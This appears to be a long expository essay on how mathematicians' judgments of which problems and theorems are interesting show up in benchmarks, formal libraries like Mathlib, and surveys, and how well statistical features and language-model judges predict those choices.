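Competition problems were the first widely used benchmarks for mathematical reasoning. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a problem has to be new, need only school mathematics and be solvable in about an hour and a half. These requirements favour problems with a short solution that depends on a clever idea, and exclude any that require a month of reading. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that AI systems now routinely solve more than 99% of MiniF2F, a set of formalised high-school-level problems.

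*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a benchmark of problems by more than 60 research mathematicians. Each problem had to be unpublished, with an answer that a program could check and that a solver had less than a 1% chance of guessing without doing the mathematics.

He helped write the hardest part, Tier 4, and says each answer there must be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more. In a sample problem by the number theorist Ken Ono, the solver must find the limit of an expression built from an infinite series and an infinite product. The solver then finds the simplest polynomial equation that this limit satisfies, evaluates the polynomial at two primes, adds the results, raises the sum to a power and divides. The answer has about 70 digits. The interesting mathematics is in the limit, and the last few steps seem mainly to turn it into a number that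 a program can check.

Because unsolved problems have no answer key, the research organisation Epoch AI asked for objects that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a polynomial with a certain property, for FrontierMath's collection of open problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that this requirement leaves out very many important questions and favours combinatorics and number theory. In Epoch AI's commentary, Dan Romik, one of the three mathematicians on the editorial board, notes that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would have met the requirement, because a program could check a counterexample, but a proof would not.

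The board sorted the problems into four levels of importance, defined by how mathematicians would react. A "solid result" would probably get little attention outside its subfield. A "major advance" would lead the typical person in a broad area to take the time to understand at least an outline of the solution. A "breakthrough" would be something the typical mathematician in any field would want to know about. Assigning a level requires predicting other people's reactions, so the labels record predictions about the mathematical community. The labels don't show disagreement, though Thomas Bloom, another board member, writes that tastes differ widely even within the board, and the third, Daniel Litt, admits that he does not care for some of the problems.

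A third approach, used in *FrontierMath Erdős*, is to state each problem in Lean and ask for a formal proof or disproof. Bloom chose 68 problems for it from the 652 open ones on his website about Erdős's questions, and calls his selection "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the 68 are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Bloom is particularly fond of these sets, as Erdős was.

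*Formal Conjectures*, a larger collection that Google DeepMind maintains, has 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures, half of which (827) come from Erdős problems. Number theory accounts for 4,689 subject labels in the whole collection, compared with 180 for algebraic geometry, which is also a major field. The maintainers acknowledge a bias towards famous conjectures and Erdős problems, and towards statements that Mathlib's existing definitions can express. A model that inferred mathematicians' interests from these proportions would greatly overestimate how much they care about Erdős problems.

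Models have now started to choose benchmark problems as well. For *OEIS Open* (2026), researchers gave Google's Gemini 2,649 open conjectures about integer sequences and asked it to pick 500 that were, among other things, "mathematically interesting". They removed eight for technical reasons and used the rest. Adamczewski and Bloom call the mathematical significance of these problems uncertain.

### How problem sets shape training

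Benchmark problems, and others like them, can also affect a model through reinforcement learning. If a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is

*J* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *wₙsₙ*,

where *sᵢ* is its chance of solving problem *i* and *wᵢ* is the share of training attempts on that problem. Training tries to increase *J*. The checker judges only whether each attempt succeeds. The developers set the weights when they choose the problems, and any problem outside the set has a weight of zero.

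Two-thirds of the 2,923 solved research statements in *Formal Conjectures* are Erdős problems. If a developer trained a model to formalise their proofs, with the same number of attempts at each, two-thirds of the attempts would go to Erdős problems, even though the proof checker applies the same rules to every proof.

A problem's difficulty also affects how much a model learns from it. Group relative policy optimisation, a training method that He counts among the ingredients of recent progress, compares several attempts at the same problem. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, two successes in eight attempts give an average reward of 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below, and training uses these differences to adjust the model. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every attempt is average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The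 most influential problems are therefore those that people chose and that the model can sometimes solve.

Rewarding a model for solving problems teaches skill more directly than taste. A model rewarded thousands of times for solving combinatorics problems will be better at combinatorics and may use combinatorial methods more often, but the reward contains no information about whether the problems were worth solving. The model would have to learn that from the surrounding text or from a reward based on human judgments, such as citations.

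A benchmark can influence training even if developers don't train on it. *First Proof* (2026) points out that FrontierMath's short answers make its problems suitable for reinforcement learning as well as automatic marking. OpenAI commissioned 300 of these problems and had access to most of the solutions. *Thinking Machines* (2025) recounts that, after this caused controversy, Epoch AI and OpenAI said a verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on them. But a developer who wants a better score can write new problems in the same style. The 125-billion-token set mentioned earlier contains 1.4 million tokens of training problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school word problems, and 3.4 billion tokens from a synthetic collection modelled on it.

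### Removing the people from a theorem

Bertrand's postulate is the theorem that for every positive whole number *n* there is a prime *p* with *n* < *p* ≤ 2*n*. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bertrand postulate*, Joseph Bertrand proposed it in 1845 from tables of primes and Pafnuty Chebyshev proved it, so the theorem is named after the person who guessed it.

Mathlib's *Bertrand's Postulate* contains a later proof by Erdős. The proof uses the number of ways to choose *n* objects from 2*n*. If there were no prime between *n* and 2*n*, all prime factors of this number would be at most 2*n*/3, making it smaller than a known lower bound. This contradiction proves the theorem for *n* ≥ 512, and a short list of primes covers the smaller cases.

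The file contains many human traces besides the proof. A training set on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, pairs individual proof steps with all the text that comes before them in the file. A model that learns to predict the next step from this set therefore gets the authors' names and the references as context every time. Suppose a developer replaced every name with a number and deleted all comments and documentation:

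| Trace in the original file | What remains |
|---|---|
| Bertrand's name in the title, tags and one of the theorem's two names | Two copies of the theorem |
| The authors, Patrick Stevens and Bolton Bailey, and the year 2020 | Nothing |
| Credit to Erdős and three references, including *Proofs from THE BOOK* | Erdős's method of proof |
| Plain-English descriptions of the theorem and several lemmas | Nothing |
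| A comment that a key inequality already holds from 464 | The number 512 |
| A note that somebody rewrote part of the proof because it was too slow | The faster version |
| The file's place in the number theory folder | Links to the entries it uses |
| The division of the argument into seven results, and their order | Both |
| The factor 2 in the theorem | The factor 2 |

*Proofs from THE BOOK* is a collection of especially elegant proofs. Its title refers to Erdős's joke that God keeps a book with the best proof of every theorem. Deleting a mention of the book from the training material removes an explicit judgment that a proof is beautiful, but leaves the proof itself.

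The file's proof of the key inequality takes logarithms and uses a function whose graph bends downwards. The function is positive at 18 and negative at 512, so it stays negative from there on. Both numbers are convenient because their doubles, 36 and 1,024, are perfect squares, which simplifies a square root in the formula. *Bertrand's postulate* (Biendarra and Eberl, 2017), written in the proof assistant Isabelle, splits the proof at 600 instead of 512, following an earlier version by John Harrison. A proof in the library of another proof assistant, Mizar, splits at 4,000. A model could therefore use the split point to predict which library an unsigned proof came from. It might also learn that people like round numbers, in decimal or in binary.

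Mathlib includes a second copy of the theorem so that people can find it under the name `bertrand` as well as under a longer name that describes the statement. The copy adds no mathematics. A model could still learn that entries with such copies tend to be important, but it would make mistakes, because Mathlib's contributors also use second names for other reasons, such as keeping an old name working after a change.

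A developer could delete the duplicates and choose every threshold by a fixed rule. The factor 2 would be much harder to remove, because it is part of the theorem. A smaller factor works for *n* ≥ 25, since there is always a prime between *n* and 6*n*/5. Mathematicians kept the weaker version partly because it is simple and covers every positive *n*, which could appeal to any reasoner, and partly because Bertrand proposed it, which is a fact about people.

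## Predicting which theorems mathematicians single out

Mathlib's documentation and lists of famous theorems record which results people have singled out. A researcher can hide these records and test how well a program recovers them from the theorems alone. Gangloff did this for Mathlib, two other formal libraries and about 20,000 papers. He compared a language-model judge with a simple formula based on measurable properties of a theorem, such as the length of its proof. If the judge does better than the formula, it has probably learned something about how people choose theorems that those properties don't capture.

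### Three records of choice

Gangloff preferred such records to a survey because they show many decisions that mathematicians made in their ordinary work, without a researcher choosing the question. He took 237,115 theorems from Mathlib, leaving out those that Lean generates automatically, and gave each up to three labels.

A theorem is *marked* if its file's documentation lists it as a main result. The Lean community's *Library Style Guidelines* show contributors how to write this list at the top of a file, under the heading "Main results". In total, 3,205 theorems are marked, or about one in 74.

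A theorem is *listed* if it appears on any of four lists that Mathlib's contributors maintain: 100 famous theorems, an extended list of more than 1,000, an overview of the library, and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum. Only 414 theorems are listed.

A theorem is *named* if the comment attached to it calls it something like "Fermat's little theorem". Gangloff found 1,684 of these by searching for capitalised words followed by a word such as "theorem" or "inequality". The search also caught phrases like "Key technical lemma", so he repeated the analysis on the 1,098 theorems named after a person, and the main findings held.

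The three labels mostly apply to different theorems. Only about 10% of the theorems that are listed or named are both, and the overlap between marked and listed theorems is 3%. So if the same properties predict all three labels, it isn't because the labels cover mostly the same theorems.

None of the labels measures interest directly, and the lists are especially uneven. Paul and Jack Abad chose the 100 famous theorems for their place in the literature, the quality of their proofs and their unexpectedness, according to University of Texas slides titled *Formalizing 100 Theorems*. Freek Wiedijk, whose page of the same name (2026) tracks which of the theorems have computer-checked proofs, calls this 1999 selection "a rather arbitrary list". It includes the rule for divisibility by 3 but not the Yoneda lemma or the fundamental theorem of Galois theory, and people have complained to him about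 both omissions. In a Lean community (2024) discussion, Johan Commelin called the list "quite disconnected from modern maths".

The other lists have their own biases. Michael Rothgang said in a Lean community (2025) discussion that the extended list's data came from Wikipedia's list of theorems. The Lean community's *Undergraduate mathematics in mathlib* takes its topics from the French curriculum.

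Gangloff assumes only that people are more likely to single out theorems they find more interesting. Fame and the needs of teaching sometimes make this false, but each distortion affects some labels more than others. An author's fame, for instance, has little effect on which results contributors mark in a Mathlib file. A pattern that appears in all three labels is therefore unlikely to come from a single distortion.

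### The formula, the judge and the score

The formula uses 15 features of a theorem that are available as soon as somebody has proved it. Some describe the statement, such as its length, the number and kind of its assumptions, and how much it differs from earlier statements in the library. Others describe the proof, such as *dependency height*, the length of the longest chain of earlier results that the theorem depends on.

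Another feature measures how widely a theorem draws on different subfields. If *pₖ* is the share of the results it uses directly that belong to subfield *k*, the feature is the entropy

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

This is 0 if all the results come from algebra, 1 if half come from algebra and half from topology, and 2 if they come equally from four subfields.

Four of the features use language models to measure a statement's *surprisal*, the average penalty −log *p* a model gets when predicting the statement, either on its own or after the text that precedes it in the file. A familiar-looking statement has low surprisal.

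Gangloff converts each feature to a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so a number theory proof counts as long only if it is long for number theory. The formula multiplies each percentile by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that best separate theorems with a given label from those without it. Gangloff tested the weights only on files he hadn't used to choose them.

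Gangloff used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model from 2024, as the judge, without training it on the labels. He asked it to rate how significant or central working mathematicians would consider each theorem, from 0 for a routine technical lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. If the model gives a 60% probability to the digit 3 and 40% to 4, the theorem's score is 3.4. He replaced each theorem's name with a placeholder, since a name like `fermat_little` might reveal how famous the theorem is.

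Much stronger models now exist, so the judge's results probably understate what current models can do. A second 2024 model, Llama-3.1-70B, ranked the theorems in nearly the same order.

Gangloff measures success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen theorem with the label ranks above a randomly chosen one without it. Suppose two labeled theorems score 9 and 5, and three unlabeled ones score 7, 4 and 2. The labeled theorem scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In Mathlib, Gangloff compares only theorems from the same subfield and then averages over subfields.

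A model with a good AUROC can still make many mistakes when few theorems are marked. If 135 of a subfield's 10,000 theorems are marked, an AUROC of 0.78 means that the marked theorems rank, on average, below about 2,200 unmarked ones.

### What predicts the choices

| Method of ranking | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
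| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use by other results | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

All the features together predict each label better than any one of them. Dependency height is the best single predictor, but it does much worse than the combination. This counts against attempts to reduce interestingness to a single quantity, such as a compression score.

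The three labels also depend on different features. Proof features predict marked theorems better than statement features do (AUROC 0.756 versus 0.674), while statement features are better for listed theorems (0.800 versus 0.744). The main result of a file therefore stands out mostly by how much work goes into proving it, whereas a famous theorem is often recognisable from its statement.

Adding a theorem's later use by other people to the 15 features changes the AUROC by no more than 0.003 for any label. Li and colleagues found that 43.9% of the links in Mathlib arise only from proofs and 8.1% only from statements, which helps explain this result. Heavy use mostly shows that a theorem is useful for proving other things. A small lemma about rearranging sums, for example, can be used in hundreds of proofs without anyone finding it interesting.

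Two other measures added little. An automated prover solved 38.1% of randomly sampled theorems but only 8.2% of labelled ones, so the chosen theorems are clearly harder, but proof length already provides most of this information. Mathematicians also favour theorems that draw on several subfields, but the distance between those subfields made no further difference, although Gangloff had expected them to prize theorems that connect distant ones.

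The judge in the table was given only the statement, while the formula also used the proof. Gangloff therefore gave the judge about 24,000 theorems with their proofs. On these theorems, the judge's AUROC was 0.761 for marked theorems, compared with 0.748 for the formula, 0.820 compared with 0.775 for listed theorems, and 0.794 compared with 0.812 for named theorems. Only the difference for listed theorems is too large to put down to chance.

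The judge and the formula rank theorems differently even where they are equally accurate. Adding the formula's features to this better-informed judge raised its AUROC by 0.029 for marked theorems, 0.014 for listed theorems and 0.041 for named theorems. If the judge's ranking depended only on the properties the formula measures, combining the two should have helped much less.

### How much the labels agree

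The people who mark, list and name theorems might have quite different tastes. To find out, Gangloff fitted one shared set of weights to all three labels, along with a small adjustment for each. He then measured how much accuracy each label loses without its adjustment. His measure, the *share*, is

*s* = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the label's own weights − 0.5).

Subtracting 0.5 removes the accuracy expected from guessing. The share is then (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5) ≈ 91% for marked theorems, (0.829 − 0.5)/(0.833 − 0.5) ≈ 99% for listed theorems, and (0.822 − 0.5)/(0.830 − 0.5) ≈ 98% for named theorems.

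These shares are high partly because the shared weights were fitted to all three labels, including the one being predicted. Gangloff also ran a harder test, using weights fitted to one label to predict another. Weights fitted to named theorems rank marked ones with an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.783 for weights fitted to marked theorems, so they keep about 73% of the signal by the same formula. Across the six possible pairings, the share ranges from 73% to 95%, which is still a lot of agreement between such different records.

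The agreement covers only what the 15 features can capture. No feature measures beauty, for example. If people who compile lists cared a great deal about beautiful proofs and people who write Mathlib files didn't care about them at all, the shares could still be close to 100%.

Under the shared weights, a theorem scores higher if its proof is long compared with its statement, if it rests on a deep chain of results from several subfields, and if it differs from earlier theorems. It scores lower if it closely resembles the results it uses. For lists, depth gets the largest extra weight. The main results of files tend to be especially novel, and people tend to name theorems with long statements that look familiar to a language model.

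That last preference may partly reflect fame. The general-purpose model predicted the statement of a named or listed theorem better than that of a theorem without the label in about 70% of pairs, but the figure was only 51% for marked theorems. A famous statement appears many times in a model's training text, which makes it easier to predict even without the name. The formula could therefore reflect a little of a theorem's reputation as well as its structure.

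### Subfields and individual authors

Weights fitted to one subfield predict that subfield's choices slightly worse than weights fitted to all of Mathlib, by 0.019 for marked theorems, 0.026 for listed and 0.010 for named. The subfield weights should do better if a combinatorialist and an algebraic geometer want different things from a theorem, as Gowers's contrast between problem-solvers and theory-builders suggests they might.

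Separate weights for each subfield do worse because a single subfield has fewer examples, which makes its weights less reliable. This noise could hide a small real difference in taste. But Gangloff also found no benefit from separate weights for about 30 categories of arXiv papers, where he had far more examples. Probability, combinatorics and computability at first seemed to have their own preferences about named theorems, but the effect disappeared when he kept only theorems named after a person.

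Gangloff found that the fields give similar weight to properties such as depth and novelty, but they may still admire different theorems. He deliberately removed differences between fields, such as one having longer proofs than another, by using percentiles within each subfield. His features also don't capture a theorem's subject matter, so his finding is compatible with geometers having no interest in combinatorics.

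Individual authors weight these properties differently. Gangloff examined which results the 500 most prolific authors in his arXiv data from 2010 to 2018 stated in their introductions. He split each author's papers into two halves and used each half to estimate how the author's weights differed from everybody's. If an author has a stable taste, the two estimates should be similar.

The correlation between the two halves of an author's papers was between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how strongly the method discouraged large differences. It was 0.01 for halves from two different authors, and 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from an author's main field. An author's choices are therefore four to six times as consistent as the field's.

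Authors differed most consistently in how much they favoured results that depend on a long chain of other results. One author might consistently put the deepest theorem in the introduction, while another puts an easier result that more readers can use. Since the records are of the same kind for every author, these differences can't come from comparing records with different purposes, as differences between lists and file headings could. They may partly reflect presentation rather than taste, though, since an introduction also has to attract readers.

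Knowing an author's personal weights improved the AUROC on that author's other papers by just 0.008. This fits the earlier argument that telling mathematicians apart would save a language model far fewer bits than learning what they have in common.

### What the judge has learned

The judge might have learned patterns in mathematics, the canon, or something about mathematicians. Gangloff's best evidence about the canon is that the judge beats the formula only on listed theorems. The judge doesn't seem to be simply recognizing famous statements, since it does no better on named theorems and its lead is about the same on all four lists (0.046 to 0.061), including the undergraduate curriculum, which contains many unglamorous results.

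Gangloff concludes that the judge's knowledge is of the canon. This is knowledge about the community, because nothing in a theorem's statement or proof determines whether French undergraduates study it. But it could be fairly shallow, since the judge's training data probably includes many textbooks and syllabuses, and may even include Mathlib's lists.

This knowledge helps predict additions to those lists. For four dates between January 2024 and July 2025, Gangloff tested how well the formula and the judge predicted which unlisted Mathlib theorems contributors would later add to a list. Depending on the date, the formula had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85 and the judge 0.85 to 0.89. Theorems that the judge ranked highly included Roth's theorem and the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, which were famous decades before anybody formalised them. The judge was therefore predicting when curators would list established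 results, not which new mathematics would become important.

Ordinary research papers are a better test, since most of their theorems will never be in any canon. Gangloff extracted 384,000 results from 20,144 arXiv papers and tried to predict which ones appeared in their paper's introduction. Features of the statement predicted this barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.529. Features of the proof reached 0.626, and the judge reached 0.669 from the statement alone.

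Ordinary papers often don't state which results a step depends on, so the formula lacked several of the best features from Mathlib. The comparison was also harder, because it set a paper's main theorem against other results that its author had thought worth including. Even so, the judge could often identify which results an author would put first, and neither the canon nor simple measurements of the statement explain this.

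The judge's training data might have included the papers. To check, Gangloff collected 1,418 suitable papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the release of the judge and of the models used to measure surprisal. Both the judge and the formula scored higher on these papers than on comparable older ones, whereas memorization should have made the newer scores lower. The judge's AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.702, and the formula's rose from 0.526 to 0.590.

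Gangloff attributes the improvement to more complete source files for the new papers. This explains the formula's gain better than the judge's, since the judge never saw the proofs. Memory of the individual papers can't explain how well either method did on the new ones. Weights fitted to the older papers worked almost as well on the new papers as weights fitted to the new papers themselves (0.587 compared with 0.590), so what authors choose to highlight seems to have changed little.

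Wording may have helped the judge. Authors write the introduction for a wider audience, so they often state a theorem there with less notation and more context than in a later section. Gangloff's method usually kept this version and dropped the repetition. A judge that had learned to recognise the style of an introduction could therefore score well without recognising an interesting theorem.

Citations offer a partial check because other mathematicians choose which results to cite. Bérczi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Connected Theorems*, used citations, journals and congress invitations to score 1.88 million theorems, but their method measures influence after the fact. Gangloff instead tested whether the judge could predict which results later papers would cite by number, as in "Theorem 3.2". The judge's AUROC was 0.591, or 0.601 when combined with the features. Whether mathematicians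 put their own result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma predicted citations better, with an AUROC of 0.625.

Adding the features and the judge to the authors' choices still raised the score by 0.025. They also had some success (0.573) when Gangloff compared only results from introductions, which removes most of the advantage of recognising introductory wording. All these figures are probably a little low because he had to reconstruct each paper's theorem numbering and sometimes matched a citation to the wrong theorem.

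The arXiv results suggest that the judge has learned a general sense of which results authors emphasise, but they don't show whether it has a model of the people who make those choices. Gangloff gave the judge each result without saying who wrote it, and asked what working mathematicians in general would think. The judge could answer well either by modelling a typical mathematician or by recognising the kind of statement that usually appears as a main theorem. A more decisive test would use the small but stable differences between authors. It would give a model some of an author's papers and have it predict that author's choices in the others.

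### Other formal libraries

Mathlib's contributors might share the habits of one community, so Gangloff applied the weights from Mathlib to two libraries with different logical foundations. These were the main library of Metamath, which uses a minimal logic, and the library of HOL Light, a long-standing proof assistant. The table compares Mathlib's shared weights with weights he fitted to each library's own choices, both using the only five features available in all three libraries.

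| Theorems to predict | Mathlib's weights | Library's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath: on the list of 100 | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Metamath: bearing a person's name | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| Metamath: with another name | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| Metamath: cited from a textbook | 0.547 | 0.580 |
| HOL Light: on the list of 100 | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light: bearing a person's name | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| HOL Light: with another name | 0.536 | 0.741 |

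Weights learned from Mathlib are better at predicting which theorems in other libraries are named after a person than weights learned from those libraries, probably because those libraries have few examples to learn from (HOL Light has only 55). The Mathlib weights fail on theorems with other kinds of names. In Metamath, most of these are elementary rules such as the commutative law, which people name because they use them constantly. The Mathlib weights give higher scores to deep theorems with long proofs, so they rank the commutative law below an ordinary theorem.

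The good result for Metamath's list of 100 is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because some of Mathlib's listed theorems come from the same 1999 list. The two communities therefore did not choose these theorems independently. The result mainly shows that theorems like these have long proofs and deep dependencies even when written in a different logic.

Theorems named after people have a similar problem, because names like "Sylow's theorems" long predate these libraries. All the people in the study share much of the same education and mathematical history. The study includes almost no applied mathematicians, or scientists who value a theorem for what it lets them calculate.

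### Definitions and near-copies of theorems

Both methods do much worse on definitions. Mathlib's files list 2,735 of its 43,306 hand-written definitions as main definitions. The judge barely distinguished these from the others, with an AUROC of 0.549, and the features available at the time of writing reached 0.609. Later use, which added nothing for theorems, did best at 0.677. Weights that Gangloff fitted to theorems were barely better than guessing, at 0.522.

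Gangloff tested whether a definition's form helps predict whether people will use it. He tried to predict which of 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 would be among the most used in the current version of Mathlib. Once he accounted for how much people already used each definition, the other features did not improve the predictions.

The last test concerned the choice between close variants of the same theorem. Bertrand's postulate, for example, guarantees a prime between *n* and 2*n*. One variant covers only multiples of 10, and another guarantees a prime between *n* and 3*n*. Both are true, but mathematicians would find them dull.

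Gangloff had Qwen2.5-32B write special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of theorems that had at least one of the three labels. He kept only variants that Lean accepted as different from the original and that an automated prover could prove. This left 1,467 groups, typically with six candidates each. Every candidate was a proved theorem, so knowing which statements are true did not help identify the one mathematicians had chosen.

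At first the formula seemed to do well. With new weights fitted to this task and the trivial variants removed, it ranked the real theorem first in 62% of groups, compared with 45% for the judge and 26% for guessing.

But most of the formula's success came from measuring how surprising each statement was given the preceding text in the file. In the file on Bertrand's postulate, everything before the theorem prepares the reader for a prime between *n* and 2*n*. That version will therefore be less surprising to a language model than one with 3*n*, regardless of which is more interesting. The author wrote the preceding text after choosing the theorem, so the text reveals which theorem the author chose.

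To measure this leak, Gangloff compared each chosen theorem with an ordinary lemma from the same file. When he placed both after the text that leads up to the theorem, the theorem was less surprising in 70% of pairs. When he placed each after its own preceding text, this fell to 54%. With the leak removed in this way, the formula still picked out the chosen theorem in about 60% of pairs and the judge in 65%, so both can tell an important theorem from a lemma to some extent.

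Choosing among variants is harder. The formula found the real theorem in 33% of groups once the trivial variants were restored and the surprisal features that use the preceding text were removed, compared with 34% for the judge and 21% for guessing. Even this small success reflected how Qwen2.5-32B tends to write each type of dull variant, rather than a general preference for the theorems mathematicians choose. When Gangloff left out one type of variant while fitting the weights, and also removed features that reveal how a variant was made, the formula chose the real theorem over weaker versions 55% of the time, over generalisations 56% and over special cases only 16%, where guessing gives 50%.

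The judge's 34% is also hard to interpret because Qwen2.5-32B both generated the variants and served as the judge, and it may have been trained on some of the real theorems in Mathlib.

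## Asking people and models what they find interesting

Surveys collect many people's judgments of the same proof or problem, so they can show how much those judgments differ. A list of main results shows only which theorems were included, not how many mathematicians would have chosen differently. Survey respondents have disagreed a lot, which complicates the idea of a language model matching human taste.

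### One proof, 112 opinions

Psychologists study personality by asking people how well each adjective in a long list describes somebody and checking which adjectives go together. For example, people who call someone rude tend to call them unsympathetic as well. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, used this method on proofs. They asked a large group of mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each adjective described it. The ratings varied along four dimensions, which Inglis and Aberdein named aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. Mathematicians tended to call a proof explanatory if they found it useful, precise and not too intricate. Beauty and simplicity were almost entirely unrelated, contrary to a long tradition of treating them as closely linked.

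Since the mathematicians had picked their own proofs, this study couldn't show whether mathematicians would agree about the same proof. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, therefore gave 112 mathematicians a single proof to rate. It proves the Sylvester–Gallai theorem: if finitely many points in the plane don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them.

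The proof starts from the line and point that are closest together, among all lines through at least two of the points and all points off those lines. Suppose the chosen line contained three of the points. Two of them would lie on the same side of the spot on the line nearest the chosen point (one might lie exactly on it). Of these two, the one nearer that spot would be closer to the line joining the chosen point to the farther one than the chosen point is to the original line. This contradicts the choice of the closest pair, so the chosen line contains exactly two points.

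This proof comes from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, which calls it "simply the best". Mathlib's file on Bertrand's postulate also cites this collection of elegant proofs. Inglis and Aberdein expected most participants to admire the proof. They measured aesthetics with four adjectives (ingenious, inspired, profound and striking), each rated from 1 to 5, for a total between 4 and 20. Only 31.5% of participants scored the proof above the midpoint of 12, while 60.4% scored it below.

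The answers were consistent, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain their wide spread. Mathematicians who called the proof ingenious tended to call it striking too. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency between such items, was 0.88, and researchers normally want at least 0.7.

A statistical method for grouping similar answers suggested three clusters. The 51 people in the largest cluster rated the proof high on aesthetics, precision and utility and low on intricacy. Another 25 found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise. The remaining 36 gave it low scores on every dimension, especially aesthetics.

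Neither career stage nor research area reliably predicted the ratings. Applied mathematicians tended to rate the proof as more intricate and less useful than pure mathematicians did, but these differences could be due to chance. The sample included only about 19 applied mathematicians and statisticians, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result resembles what Gangloff inferred from papers, where individual authors had small but stable preferences and subfields had none that he could detect. Inglis and Aberdein say they have no good hypothesis about what causes the individual differences.

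Mathematicians may agree more about other proofs, but this one has received unusually strong praise in print. A model trained on *Proofs from THE BOOK* is exposed to the claim that the proof is the best, but not to the views of the majority who would disagree, because people seldom write down that a proof didn't impress them. Inglis and Aberdein also counted adjectives before the word "proof" in 1.83 million words from MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians answer each other's questions. They found 92 cases of "nice proof", 36 of "elegant proof" and 23 of "beautiful proof". No word like "ugly" or "boring" reached 20, the minimum for their table. A model trained on such text would learn fairly well what mathematicians praise, but little about how many of them agree.

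Mathematicians may also agree about a proof partly because they have heard others praise it. In *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein report a later experiment in which mathematicians' judgments of a proof's aesthetic qualities tended to conform to those of others. A single person's taste may not be very stable either. In a 2025 discussion on the Lean community's forum, a participant wrote that his sense of which results are interesting differs substantially from his colleagues' and can change with what he has read earlier in the day.

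### Interesting theorems in geometry

Theorems can be interesting for reasons other than beauty, and programs that generate geometry theorems need to account for those reasons too. Given a diagram, such a program can deduce every property that follows from its rules, but most are trivial. Programmers have tried to filter out the trivial ones by counting the symbols in a statement, the steps in its derivation or its uses in later theorems. Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024), in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, call these filters speculative because nobody had checked them against the opinions of a large group of experts.

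Quaresma and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for asking experts. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether the set of statements it recognises has a given property, unless all such sets have the property or none do. They apply this to the property of containing interesting theorems, and conclude that a program can at best use rules of thumb to look for such theorems. This conclusion is too strong, because Rice's theorem applies equally to the property of containing a theorem about triangles, and a program can easily check whether a given theorem mentions a triangle. The better reason to survey experts is that nobody has a good definition of "interesting".

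Quaresma and colleagues planned to begin with a questionnaire for experts, including schoolteachers and university researchers. Each expert was to name at least five geometry theorems that they found interesting and five that they didn't, with at least five adjectives to explain each choice. A different group of experts would then judge theorems from the first survey and rate how far each suggested characteristic explained their verdict. The plan covers only geometry, partly because Quaresma's group feared that a survey of all mathematics would bring in too many divergent ideas.

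In Quaresma and Graziani's 2026 analysis, as Gangloff summarises it, the experts' reasons fell under six headings: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. Some of these resemble the dimensions that Inglis and Aberdein found for proofs. But surprise and historical relevance depend on what people already knew or had tried, so a program can't work them out from the statement and proof alone. Pedagogical relevance may be on the list partly because schoolteachers took part.

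Experts could share all six criteria and still disagree about which theorems are interesting. For instance, two geometers may both value surprise, but a given theorem may surprise only one of them.

### Giving models the same questions

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, compared people's ratings of mathematical problems with those of language models. They recruited 63 people with college-level mathematics through the research recruitment website Prolific. The invitation asked people to take part only if they found maths problems interesting. Each participant thought about ten problems for at least a minute each, rated their interest and difficulty from 0 to 100, and gave short reasons. Participants could interpret "interesting" however they liked.

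The study used 18 problems. Eight came from American school competitions, and eight were variants that the researchers wrote by changing a number, adding or removing a step, or making the wording ambiguous. In one original problem, Lucius counts backward by 7s from 100, and the solver must find his tenth number. In the variant, the solver must find the fifth. Each participant saw one version of every problem, plus two control problems. One control was "What is 28 + 13?", and the researchers excluded anyone who rated its interest above 90.

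Twelve models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen rated the same problems with nearly the same instructions. Each model rated each problem 20 times, because language models generate text partly at random and can give a different rating each time.

### Agreement on averages

For each problem, Mishra and colleagues averaged the people's interest ratings and, separately, each model's. They then calculated *R*², the squared correlation between the people's averages and each model's. *R*² is 1 if the two sets of averages lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against each other and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 across the models and was highest for the Mistral models.

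For reference, the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and compared the halves in the same way. The average *R*² was 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.87), so the best model agreed with people slightly better than the two halves agreed with each other.

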